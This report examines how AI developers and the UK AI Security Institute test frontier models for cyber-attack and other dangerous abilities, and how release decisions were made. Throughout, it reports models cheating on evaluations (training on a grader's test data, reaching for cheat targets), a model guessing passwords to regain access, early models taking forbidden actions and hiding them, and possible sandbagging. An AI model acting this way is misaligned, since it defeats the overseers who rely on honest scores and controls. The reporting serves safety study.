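Anthropic runs its automated chemistry and biology tasks on several snapshots of a model, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Testers need a version that rarely refuses because a model scores zero whether it refuses a task or lacks the skill to do it. The company reports the highest score that any version reached. Trials with human experts take longer, so the company ran those on an earlier helpful-only snapshot, after checking that the snapshot's scores on the automated tasks were close to the released model's.

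To elicit the model's capabilities in the biology tests, staff gave it tools, read the records of failed attempts and rewrote their prompts to address what had gone wrong. They put less effort into elicitation in the published security tests, which they ran at default settings with extended thinking switched off, although the model could use a separate tool to think between steps.

A program, a person or another model must then score the attempts. When Anthropic ran ExploitGym on Opus 5 and other models, each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, which is a weak check. Testers also have to read the record of each attempt, because a model can get a score that overstates its ability. In the AI research tests, Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen there before. Once it moved the real work outside the timed part of the program, and once it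 found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic threw those scores out.

All five models that AISI examined broke the rules in some of its security tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases.

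A model's score is easier to interpret when people have attempted the same task. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, had given 57 skilled people an unpublished RNA design problem, and Anthropic gave the same problem to Mythos Preview. The model's average score was better than three quarters of the human scores but worse than the best one.

Outside testers also get access before release and can sometimes choose freely what to test, but they are often short of time. One group gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five main insights. The testers could let it run only a limited number of experiments, so they treated their results as a minimum estimate of its ability.

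The last stage is to monitor the model while staff use it. During internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In one case, someone accidentally logged an early version out of a service, and the model tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. OpenAI monitored everything GPT-6 Astra did, including its written reasoning, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

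### Where an unlisted ability could turn up

Nobody builds tasks for a harm that isn't on the list, so the first stages can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought of. Someone could still notice it in the records of test runs, in tests that outsiders choose, or in ordinary work that staff give the model. The password guessing was found during internal use, and the new forms of cheating during checks on tests that measured something else.

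AISI had a similar experience in late 2026, when it tested whether two OpenAI models could take control of a simulated company network. The records also showed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which a tester who recorded only success or failure would have missed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on any of its earlier cyber ranges.

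Exploit development was an easier case, because Anthropic had already tested Opus 4.6 for it. But most of the work showing how good Mythos Preview was at it seems to have come after February 24, when the model became widely available to staff. The 24-hour review before that date had a different purpose, so staff apparently used the model for a while before anyone measured its most dangerous ability.

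### From puzzles to networks

Cybench tests models on capture-the-flag challenges from four hacking competitions. Mythos Preview got a perfect score, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough for frontier models.

CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 tasks based on known vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The model gets a general description of a weakness and has to find and reproduce it. With one attempt at each task, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65.

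Mythos Preview therefore failed about half as often as Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, which is good progress but far smaller than the jump from about 1% to about 72% on the Firefox test. The difference arises because a CyberGym task ends once the model has reproduced the flaw, which is roughly where exploit development begins. The CyberGym scores alone would have given no reason to expect the exploits. By July 2026, Anthropic had dropped the benchmark as saturated.

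Models also improved on AISI's capture-the-flag puzzles. None could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. AISI had already started to build harder tests, called cyber ranges, with a mix of operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI designed its own ranges because capture-the-flag puzzles are too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represent the monitoring that real defenders use.

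### AISI's cyber ranges

The table gives AISI's published results on three ranges. The Last Ones is the 32-step attack on a company network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Zero Energy is the newest and hardest of the three.

| Range | Model | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|
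| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early snapshot | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later snapshot | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 5, early snapshot | 8 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, early snapshot | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later snapshot | 3 of 10 |
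| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network and is not penalized for setting off alerts. The early snapshot of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI found that the snapshot was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

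The later snapshot solved the range twice as often, but ten attempts each are too few to show how much better it was. If two equally good snapshots made ten attempts each and had nine successes between them, the split would be at least as uneven as six to three 37% of the time by chance. Cooling Tower is clearer evidence of improvement, because no model had solved it before. The early snapshot's failure there does not show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the office-network part of the range and never reached them. GPT-5.5's count on The Last Ones is also slightly uncertain, because AISI's April report gave it as 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch, and its May report gave it as 3 of 10.

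AISI and the security company SpecterOps built Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The model starts without any login details and has to recover an encoded version of the research administrator's password. Office work, administration and research each have a separate system of user accounts. The company's protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for its administrators and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

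Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault stopped the only GPT-6 Astra run that did not finish. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. A Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it worked poorly with the simulation software, and the machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. One condition made the test harder: the models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up.

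AISI had also misconfigured a router, so the models could reach protected internal servers from the start instead of having to break into the outer machines first. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time, so the mistake alone doesn't explain the newer models' success. But the results don't show that those models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to fix the mistake and test both starting positions. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

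### Why a score is usually a minimum

A model may fail a test because it reaches its token limit. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* describes a study in which the institute (AISI) ran frontier models on seven benchmarks with different token limits. For about 8% of the security tasks, models succeeded only when they could use more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. On software tasks, success rates rose by about 25% when the limit went from one million tokens to ten million. On a medical benchmark, raising the limit above the standard level made no difference. AISI thinks a higher limit helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it functions.

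The token budget a model needs also grows quickly with the length of the task. AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. No model in the study solved The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, so if AISI had applied the 50-million limit it uses for its hardest puzzles, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures.

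A weak scaffold can hide just as much. In one of Anthropic's AI research tests, which asks the model to speed up a piece of code, Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need eight hours to reach 200 times and 40 hours to reach 300. Changing the software around the model therefore moved its result from just short of a day's expert work to well past a week's. Some changes matter less. When Anthropic told Opus 5 to continue whenever it stopped early on ExploitBench, its average rose only from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 capabilities.

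When a model scores close to 100% on a test, the test has little room to show that a later model is better. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on simulated network attacks, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 94% and 100%. The gap was much larger on Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved and GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run.

Results from a snapshot may also be out of date by the time the model is released. AISI's two tests of Mythos Preview show how much can change. AISI's result for Opus 5 also comes from an early snapshot.

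Some errors are simple mistakes in how a test is set up or graded. While preparing the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic found that its Cybench grader had marked some correct answers as wrong, so some of its published scores for older models were too low. It also found that its AI research tests had limited every model to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, although some could handle a million. Anthropic then repeated the tests for Opus 4.6. The new scores did not change its earlier conclusions about risk, but nobody could have known that until Anthropic corrected the error.

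Rare successes are easy to miss in a small sample. In the newer OSS-Fuzz test, Opus 5 took complete control of the program on 4 of about 830 targets. A tester who picked 100 of those targets at random would have a 60% chance of missing all four. A tester who missed them would report that the model could crash programs but not take them over, even though an attacker who can try every target will find the four.

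A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Either could make a score too low without leaving an obvious error. When testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for signs of test recognition in the model's internal activity, including signs absent from its written reasoning, and tried suppressing them. Anthropic found that Opus 5 recognised tests fairly often, though less often than some other recent models, and its monitoring found no sandbagging. But a model that was good at sandbagging would be hard to catch through monitoring, so AISI has staged an exercise to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

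### What Anthropic noticed late

The Mythos Preview system card admits that Anthropic found oversights late in the evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating its models' capabilities and overestimating the reliability of monitoring their written reasoning. Anthropic says it isn't confident it has found every problem of this kind. The admission is useful because readers of a system card usually see only the final scores and can't tell how close the company came to publishing wrong ones.

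Anthropic also admits that its conclusions rest more and more on judgement. Mythos Preview passed the company's thresholds on nearly all its AI research tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use those tasks to show that the model fell short of a dangerous level. The company concluded that the model could not greatly speed up AI research, relying mainly on what its staff had seen while using it. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

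Some of the evidence came from a survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on its scaffold. With the previous model, such numbers had fallen after Anthropic discussed the answers with respondents. Anthropic suspected the same would happen this time, but it did not have those conversations. Even if the suspicion was right, it was poor practice not to follow up on the least reassuring answers.

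Staff can also overestimate a model. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic looked into these claims and found that each contribution was smaller than it had seemed or different in kind. In some cases the model had just reliably carried out a person's plan. Reports that the model can't do something would also be worth checking, because those are the ones that could hide a dangerous ability.

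### What users found after release

People outside a company keep testing its models after release, often more patiently than the company did. In April 2026, soon after the Mythos Preview announcement, a researcher at the security company Hacktron asked a released Claude Opus model to write an exploit for an outdated version of Chrome built into the chat app Discord. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that the model succeeded after a week, using 2.3 billion tokens at a cost of $2,283. AISI allows 1/23 as many tokens for an attempt on a cyber range.

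The researcher also spent about 20 hours helping the model. He noticed when it was repeating itself, ended sessions that were making no progress and suggested more promising directions, but he did not explain how to write exploits. An unaided test would have missed this ability, though a real attacker could easily supply the same help. AISI did not measure how much its models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy, so that result does not cover this risk.

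A second Hacktron project shows how quickly an attempt that fails with one model can succeed with the next. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how the project's researchers broke into OpenAI's systems in July. On July 23, they began to examine the software behind OpenAI's public forum. Opus 4.8 found that an image-processing library the forum used lacked certain security fixes, which left a serious memory flaw open.

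Opus 4.8 could find the flaw but not exploit it. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* quotes the researchers as saying that the model "struggled across several sessions to produce a working exploit". Anthropic then released Opus 5, and an agent running on it produced a working exploit within hours. On July 25, the researchers used this exploit to take control of the forum. They combined it with a separate flaw in OpenAI's login system to get into employees' ChatGPT accounts, and through those to internal code. As proof, they submitted a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's code and then stopped. OpenAI fixed its side of the problem the same day.

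The comparison wasn't controlled, because by the time Opus 5 arrived, the researchers had already found the flaw and learned from the failed sessions, and they let the new model try repeatedly on their own copy of the forum software. Opus 4.8 might also have succeeded with more effort. But the result agrees with Anthropic's tests, in which Opus 5 wrote about six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. Anthropic published those figures on the day it released Opus 5.

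So Anthropic's testing had found the ability in time, but the company could not have learned from a benchmark how easily skilled people could use the model to break into a major AI company. In a statement that TechRadar quotes, the researchers wrote that the attack took only a few hours of human time. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* reports that they had a version of Claude that Anthropic offers to vetted security professionals. The case shows why companies need to test models with the safeguards off, since that was much closer to what these users had, but it does not show what an ordinary customer could have done.

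The wider project also found flaws in how companies such as Slack, Zoom and Meta process images. Three researchers worked on it for two months and spent less than $3,000 on tokens. They reported that the AI could adapt the exploit to each new company within a day or two. They knew of only one company that had noticed.

### What a failed attempt can support

When a model fails a test, testers can conclude only that they did not find the ability with the effort they made. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit in Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox, but did not produce a complete exploit by itself "under the conditions tested". OpenAI added that a benchmark can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

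What a test finds depends as much on the choice of target as on the effort put in. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", while AISI found that the same model could take over a hardened simulated network every time. Both results can be right, because the targets differed and AISI's network lacked some protections. But anyone who had read Irregular's finding as a general limit on the model's abilities would have been badly misled.

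OpenAI also began taking precautions because its own early tests of Astra gave no clear answer. The tests did not establish that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety policy, which requires the ability to attack well-defended systems without human help. But OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that level.

The number of attempts sets a limit on what a failure can show. If the true success rate is *q*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

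*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 10 failures, the true rate could still be 26%; after 100, 3%; and after 1,000, 0.3%. Even 100 failures would not be very reassuring, because at a 3% success rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker uses the same set-up as the tester. A better scaffold or a larger budget could raise *q*, and repeating the weaker test would not detect the increase.

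A negative result is therefore stronger if testers keep raising the budget until the score stops improving, and if several teams try different scaffolds on both the final model and a version without safeguards. It is also stronger if testers show that their elicitation method works. For example, one team could train a model to hide an ability, and a second team could then try to bring it out. If the second team fails, its failure to find an ability in a new model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities, as part of a wider case that the model is safe.

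How far a model gets before it fails also matters. As of July 2026, no model that AISI had tested had solved another of its ranges, the 23-step Doing Life. Opus 5 failed too, but Anthropic reports that it reached step 22, one step further than any earlier model. A pass-or-fail score would not distinguish this result from a failure at step 3, so a developer who saw only that score might expect the next model to fail as well.

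## Why unplanned capabilities complicate release decisions

When testers find a dangerous ability, the developer has to decide, often within weeks, who may use the model. Safety policies are meant to settle much of that decision in advance. The developer sets capability thresholds and lists the safeguards each one requires. It then tests each new model, and if one reaches a threshold, the safeguards have to be ready before release.

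METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, out of twenty that promised one at or after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Writing these policies early lets a company think about the danger before it has a finished product and customers waiting for it, and lets outsiders check later whether the company kept its word. But a policy may not cover the ability that testers find.

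### Three policies compared

Anthropic's main policy is its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8. OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version came out in April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind's is its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which reached version 3.0 in September 2025.

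| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI |
| Margin or early alert | No fixed margin, but the research threshold also counts progress the company expects | Two levels, High and Critical, with precautions when the company cannot rule a level out | Early-warning tests with an alert set below the dangerous level |
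| If an unlisted ability appears | The company may pause or restrict the model but does not have to | Five criteria for deciding whether to track it | Google can revise the framework |

Anthropic, the company that found the exploits, is the only one of the three whose main policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. It describes its tiers for cyber offence and other risks in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's AI law, SB 53. The two documents also define catastrophe differently. The main policy, the scaling policy, covers existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, while the compliance framework starts at more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. A model that can break into browsers could easily cause a catastrophe that meets the compliance framework's definition but falls far short of the scaling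 policy's.

Anthropic wants the large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities named in law as a catastrophic risk. It is one of four such risks in the company's proposal for regulation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

OpenAI had named cyberattacks in advance, so it had a definition ready when it needed one. But according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's second version, the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical rating, the highest level.

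Safety margins have proved hard to keep. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective computing power, so that if a model passed its tests, a successor using several times as much would still be safe. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because it could not predict the buffer confidently with its methods. It thought the risk was minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later. Such a prediction would have helped with the jump in exploit development.

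Google's alerts worked as intended in 2025, when it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for a cyber capability level but not the level itself. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Such an alert gives early warning only if abilities improve in small enough steps. If Anthropic had set one at a 20% success rate on the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 would not have triggered it, with a success rate of about 1%. Mythos Preview would have, but its success rate was already about 72%.

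OpenAI has the most detailed rule for abilities that are not on its list. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks an ability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The measurability condition is hard to apply to a newly discovered ability, because there may be no test for it yet. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, which shows that revision can work, but revision takes time that a company may not have once a model is finished.

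### A European duty to forecast

The European Union goes further than these policies by asking companies to predict when they will reach higher levels of risk. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter define tiers for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to society. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

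For these tiers, the company then has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, drawing on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. It also has to explain its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. METR's (2025) template to help companies write such a framework includes a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

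These estimates are supposed to inform decisions. Under the Code, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises it, signatories decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. A company that expects to reach a new tier in four months could start building safeguards now.

This comes closer than anything else in force to requiring the dated forecasts that were missing before Mythos Preview. Cyber offence is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that companies must also follow a structured process to identify others. Still, a company can estimate a date only for a tier it has defined. The Code also lets companies give regulators the full framework and publish at most a summary, so outsiders may never learn whether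 the estimates were accurate.

Laws that use training computation to decide which models to cover leave another gap. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal obligations in Europe and California, also relies on legal computing thresholds, whereas its Preparedness Framework does not. Better training methods can produce a dangerous ability without more computing power, so a rule based on computation could fail to cover the models whose abilities surprised people.

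### The decision on Mythos Preview

Anthropic's first decision about Mythos Preview was to let its own staff use it from February 24, 2026, after the 24-hour review. The public heard of the model six weeks later.

Anthropic later admitted in the system card that it had not understood the risk from early versions when it began using them internally. Some of those versions took actions they clearly should not have taken, and in rarer cases seemed to hide what they had done. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also reports errors in Anthropic's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The company did not think these errors posed a significant safety risk with this model, but it considered the same level of care too low for more capable ones.

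Internal use deserves almost as much caution as a public release. Staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, often as an autonomous agent, so any harmful action could have affected the systems Anthropic uses to build its next models. One day of review was very little time to look for such behaviour in a model the company already expected to be much stronger than its predecessors. A longer review would have slowed research, but Anthropic could also have started with a few users and isolated computers.

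Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect the day internal use began. Under earlier versions, the company had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment in the new version, arguing that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on its models.

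When Anthropic announced the restricted release on April 7, it explained in a footnote to the system card that its scaling policy did not require the restriction. The company had assessed the four dangers named in the policy and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. The main reason for the restriction was the model's cyber skills, which were not among those four dangers.

Anthropic was free to do this. Five days earlier, it had amended its policy to make clear that it could pause development even when the policy did not require it, and it described the change as a clarification of what had always been true. Its discretion probably led to a better result here than the written rules would have. But releasing the model to everyone would not have broken the policy either, so outsiders could not use the policy to predict the decision or hold the company to it.

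The selected organisations could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their work with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which looked for three kinds of request:

- prohibited uses, such as building a computer worm, which almost never have an innocent purpose
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits
- ordinary dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

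It did not block any of these, because the partners needed them for defence. For future models on general release, it planned to block the first kind and, in many or most cases, the second.

### Five options and their costs

A developer in this position can release the model to everyone, release it with safeguards that block dangerous requests, limit it to vetted users, delay the release, or try to remove the skill. It can also combine these options or switch between them.

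| Option | Defenders | Ordinary users | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Get the skill at once, but so do attackers | Get the whole model | Can learn from its outputs |
| Blocking safeguards | Lose some legitimate security work | Face some mistaken refusals | Can attract customers by blocking less |
| Vetted access | Selected organisations get a head start; the rest wait | Wait, or use an older model | Gain time to release something similar |
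| Delay | Get no help from the model | Wait | Gain time and may be less careful |
| Removing the skill | Lose the tool | May get a weaker coding model | Keep the skill in their own models |

General release looks worst when thousands of flaws are still unfixed, because defenders have to fix every flaw and get the fixes installed, while an attacker needs only one usable flaw. Release becomes more reasonable as fixes progress and similar models become available elsewhere.

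Blocking harmful requests lets most people use the model, but no filter catches them all. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep rephrasing a request, so OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It warns that these checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

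Defenders bear much of this burden. Anthropic has invited security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's safeguards. These reports help Anthropic close gaps, but they don't help legitimate researchers whose requests look too much like attacks.

If developers could remove a model's hacking ability, they would not have to decide whom to trust with it. So far this has worked only in part, since Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after Moonshot removed security material from its later training. Success would also deprive defenders of a useful tool, while attackers would look for another model.

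Delaying a release may make everyone safer if the company uses the time to build safeguards and help others repair software. If it only waits, defenders lose as much time as attackers, and a rival may release a similar model first. Vetted access was probably the best of the five options in April, because only it let repairs begin while keeping the model away from most attackers.

### How much time restriction buys

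Anthropic's restriction had been in place for only about a month when GPT-5.5 came fairly close to matching Mythos Preview. Some protection remained, because OpenAI had its own safeguards and attackers who use a hosted model risk losing their accounts.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem because anyone can remove their safeguards. AISI puts these models four to seven months behind the frontier. If that lag held for this jump, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive between early August and early November, though Kimi K3 was still weak at exploits in July.

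The faster defenders repair software, the more they gain from the extra time. Suppose that every 45 days they fix half of the remaining flaws and get the fixes installed. They would deal with 37% of the flaws within one month, 84% within four and 96% within seven. The restriction would therefore protect only a minority of the flawed software in time if a rival arrived after a month, but nearly all of it if an open model arrived after seven.

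Repair times vary widely. Browsers usually update themselves within days, while a hospital may use the same equipment for years without an update. For a flaw reported on April 7, Anthropic's 135-day limit on keeping the details private ended on August 20, within the range of dates for an open model. The repair estimate also holds only if the list of flaws stops growing. If each new model finds more of them, defenders will need another head start each time.

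Competition also affects how long a company is willing to wait. In its current scaling policy, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The term covers only models that cross the threshold for automated research, which Mythos Preview did not. OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Both positions are understandable, since one company can't control the whole industry, but they mean that a company's safeguards may depend on how less careful competitors behave.

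### Protection or marketing?

The case for restricting Mythos Preview is that almost none of the flaws it had found had been fixed, and the organisations with access maintained software that many other people depend on. Giving those organisations a few months' head start could protect these people too.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since listed the delay of Mythos among the decisions that cost his company a good deal. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions on the list were costly and doesn't think any was a nefarious scheme. But he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, so the cost of a decision doesn't prove that Anthropic made it for safety alone.

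Critics see a commercial benefit in the same restraint, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) argues that "responsible AI company" was always a market position. The blog points out that in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the company gave up its binding promise to pause, and that by late May its valuation had reached $965 billion. The blog does not claim that the two events are connected, and the dates can't show that they are.

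Outside tests confirmed the advance in exploits, so Anthropic's marketing incentive does not show that it invented the danger. If Anthropic had wanted only publicity, it could have delayed the release briefly without working on repairs, which would have cost much less than giving away up to $100 million in credits.

The complaint about concentrated access is harder to answer. Anthropic chose which organisations could look for flaws in their own software and which had to wait. Large companies were likely to be chosen because so many people use their products, but they were also best able to pay for other kinds of security work. A small open-source project might be just as important and have only a few volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, for example, needed someone else to run the scan on curl, even though it is on billions of machines. Anthropic included open-source partners and later offered a scanning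 service, but in April a maintainer who wasn't chosen could do little except wait for a report.

Outsiders also had trouble checking Anthropic's claims. Giving AISI and other testers access helped, because they could measure the ability without revealing the unfixed flaws. But the public still could not check the number of serious flaws or judge whether Anthropic had chosen the right partners. An independent body could have reviewed both under a duty of confidentiality.

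The same problem affects the scaling policy as a whole. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the new Risk Reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting. It prefers an honest account of a company's limits to promises the company won't keep, though it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments because Anthropic can change it at any time. On that view, restricting Mythos Preview was a good decision, but nobody should count on the company to do the same again.

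### When the government overruled the release

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to withdraw both models altogether. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An executive order from the same month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) nonetheless calls the result a licensing system in practice, because the government had shown that it could stop a release.

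A government can hold every developer to the same standard, so that a careful one doesn't lose customers to a rival that skips the safeguards. Officials may also know about threats they can't share with a company. But these benefits depend on clear rules, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A developer that doesn't know which abilities will lead to an intervention can't prepare for one, and customers can't tell how likely they are to lose a model they rely on.

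The June order also came after the release. Withdrawing a model that people already use interrupts legitimate work, including security work. A review before release would have been less disruptive if officials had enough time and expertise to test for abilities that neither they nor the developer had expected.

### A Critical model on general release

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August. On the night of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

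Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI confirmed this rating for Astra on September 1. In tests led by experts, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. On a benchmark of recent flaws, it had found and used two zero-days that were not part of the task.

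OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first public warning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the most capable the company had broadly deployed and its first to reach Critical.

The rating determined the terms of the release. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited group of organisations, then over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and developers. The public version reviews code for security but refuses requests for working demonstrations of exploits. A small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work from the start, and more defenders were to get this access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

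OpenAI had also slowed the model's development. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in and Astra's early results as OpenAI's two reasons for concern. OpenAI restarted one large training run on August 28, after the new security requirements were in place.

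The argument for release depended on how willing Astra was to attack, as well as how skilled it was. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding computer systems that a model could attack to cheat. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This was encouraging after what had happened to Hugging Face. But Astra might have behaved well because it recognised the test, and a well-behaved model can still help a malicious user who gets past its refusals. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research, which provide some evidence beyond OpenAI's own.

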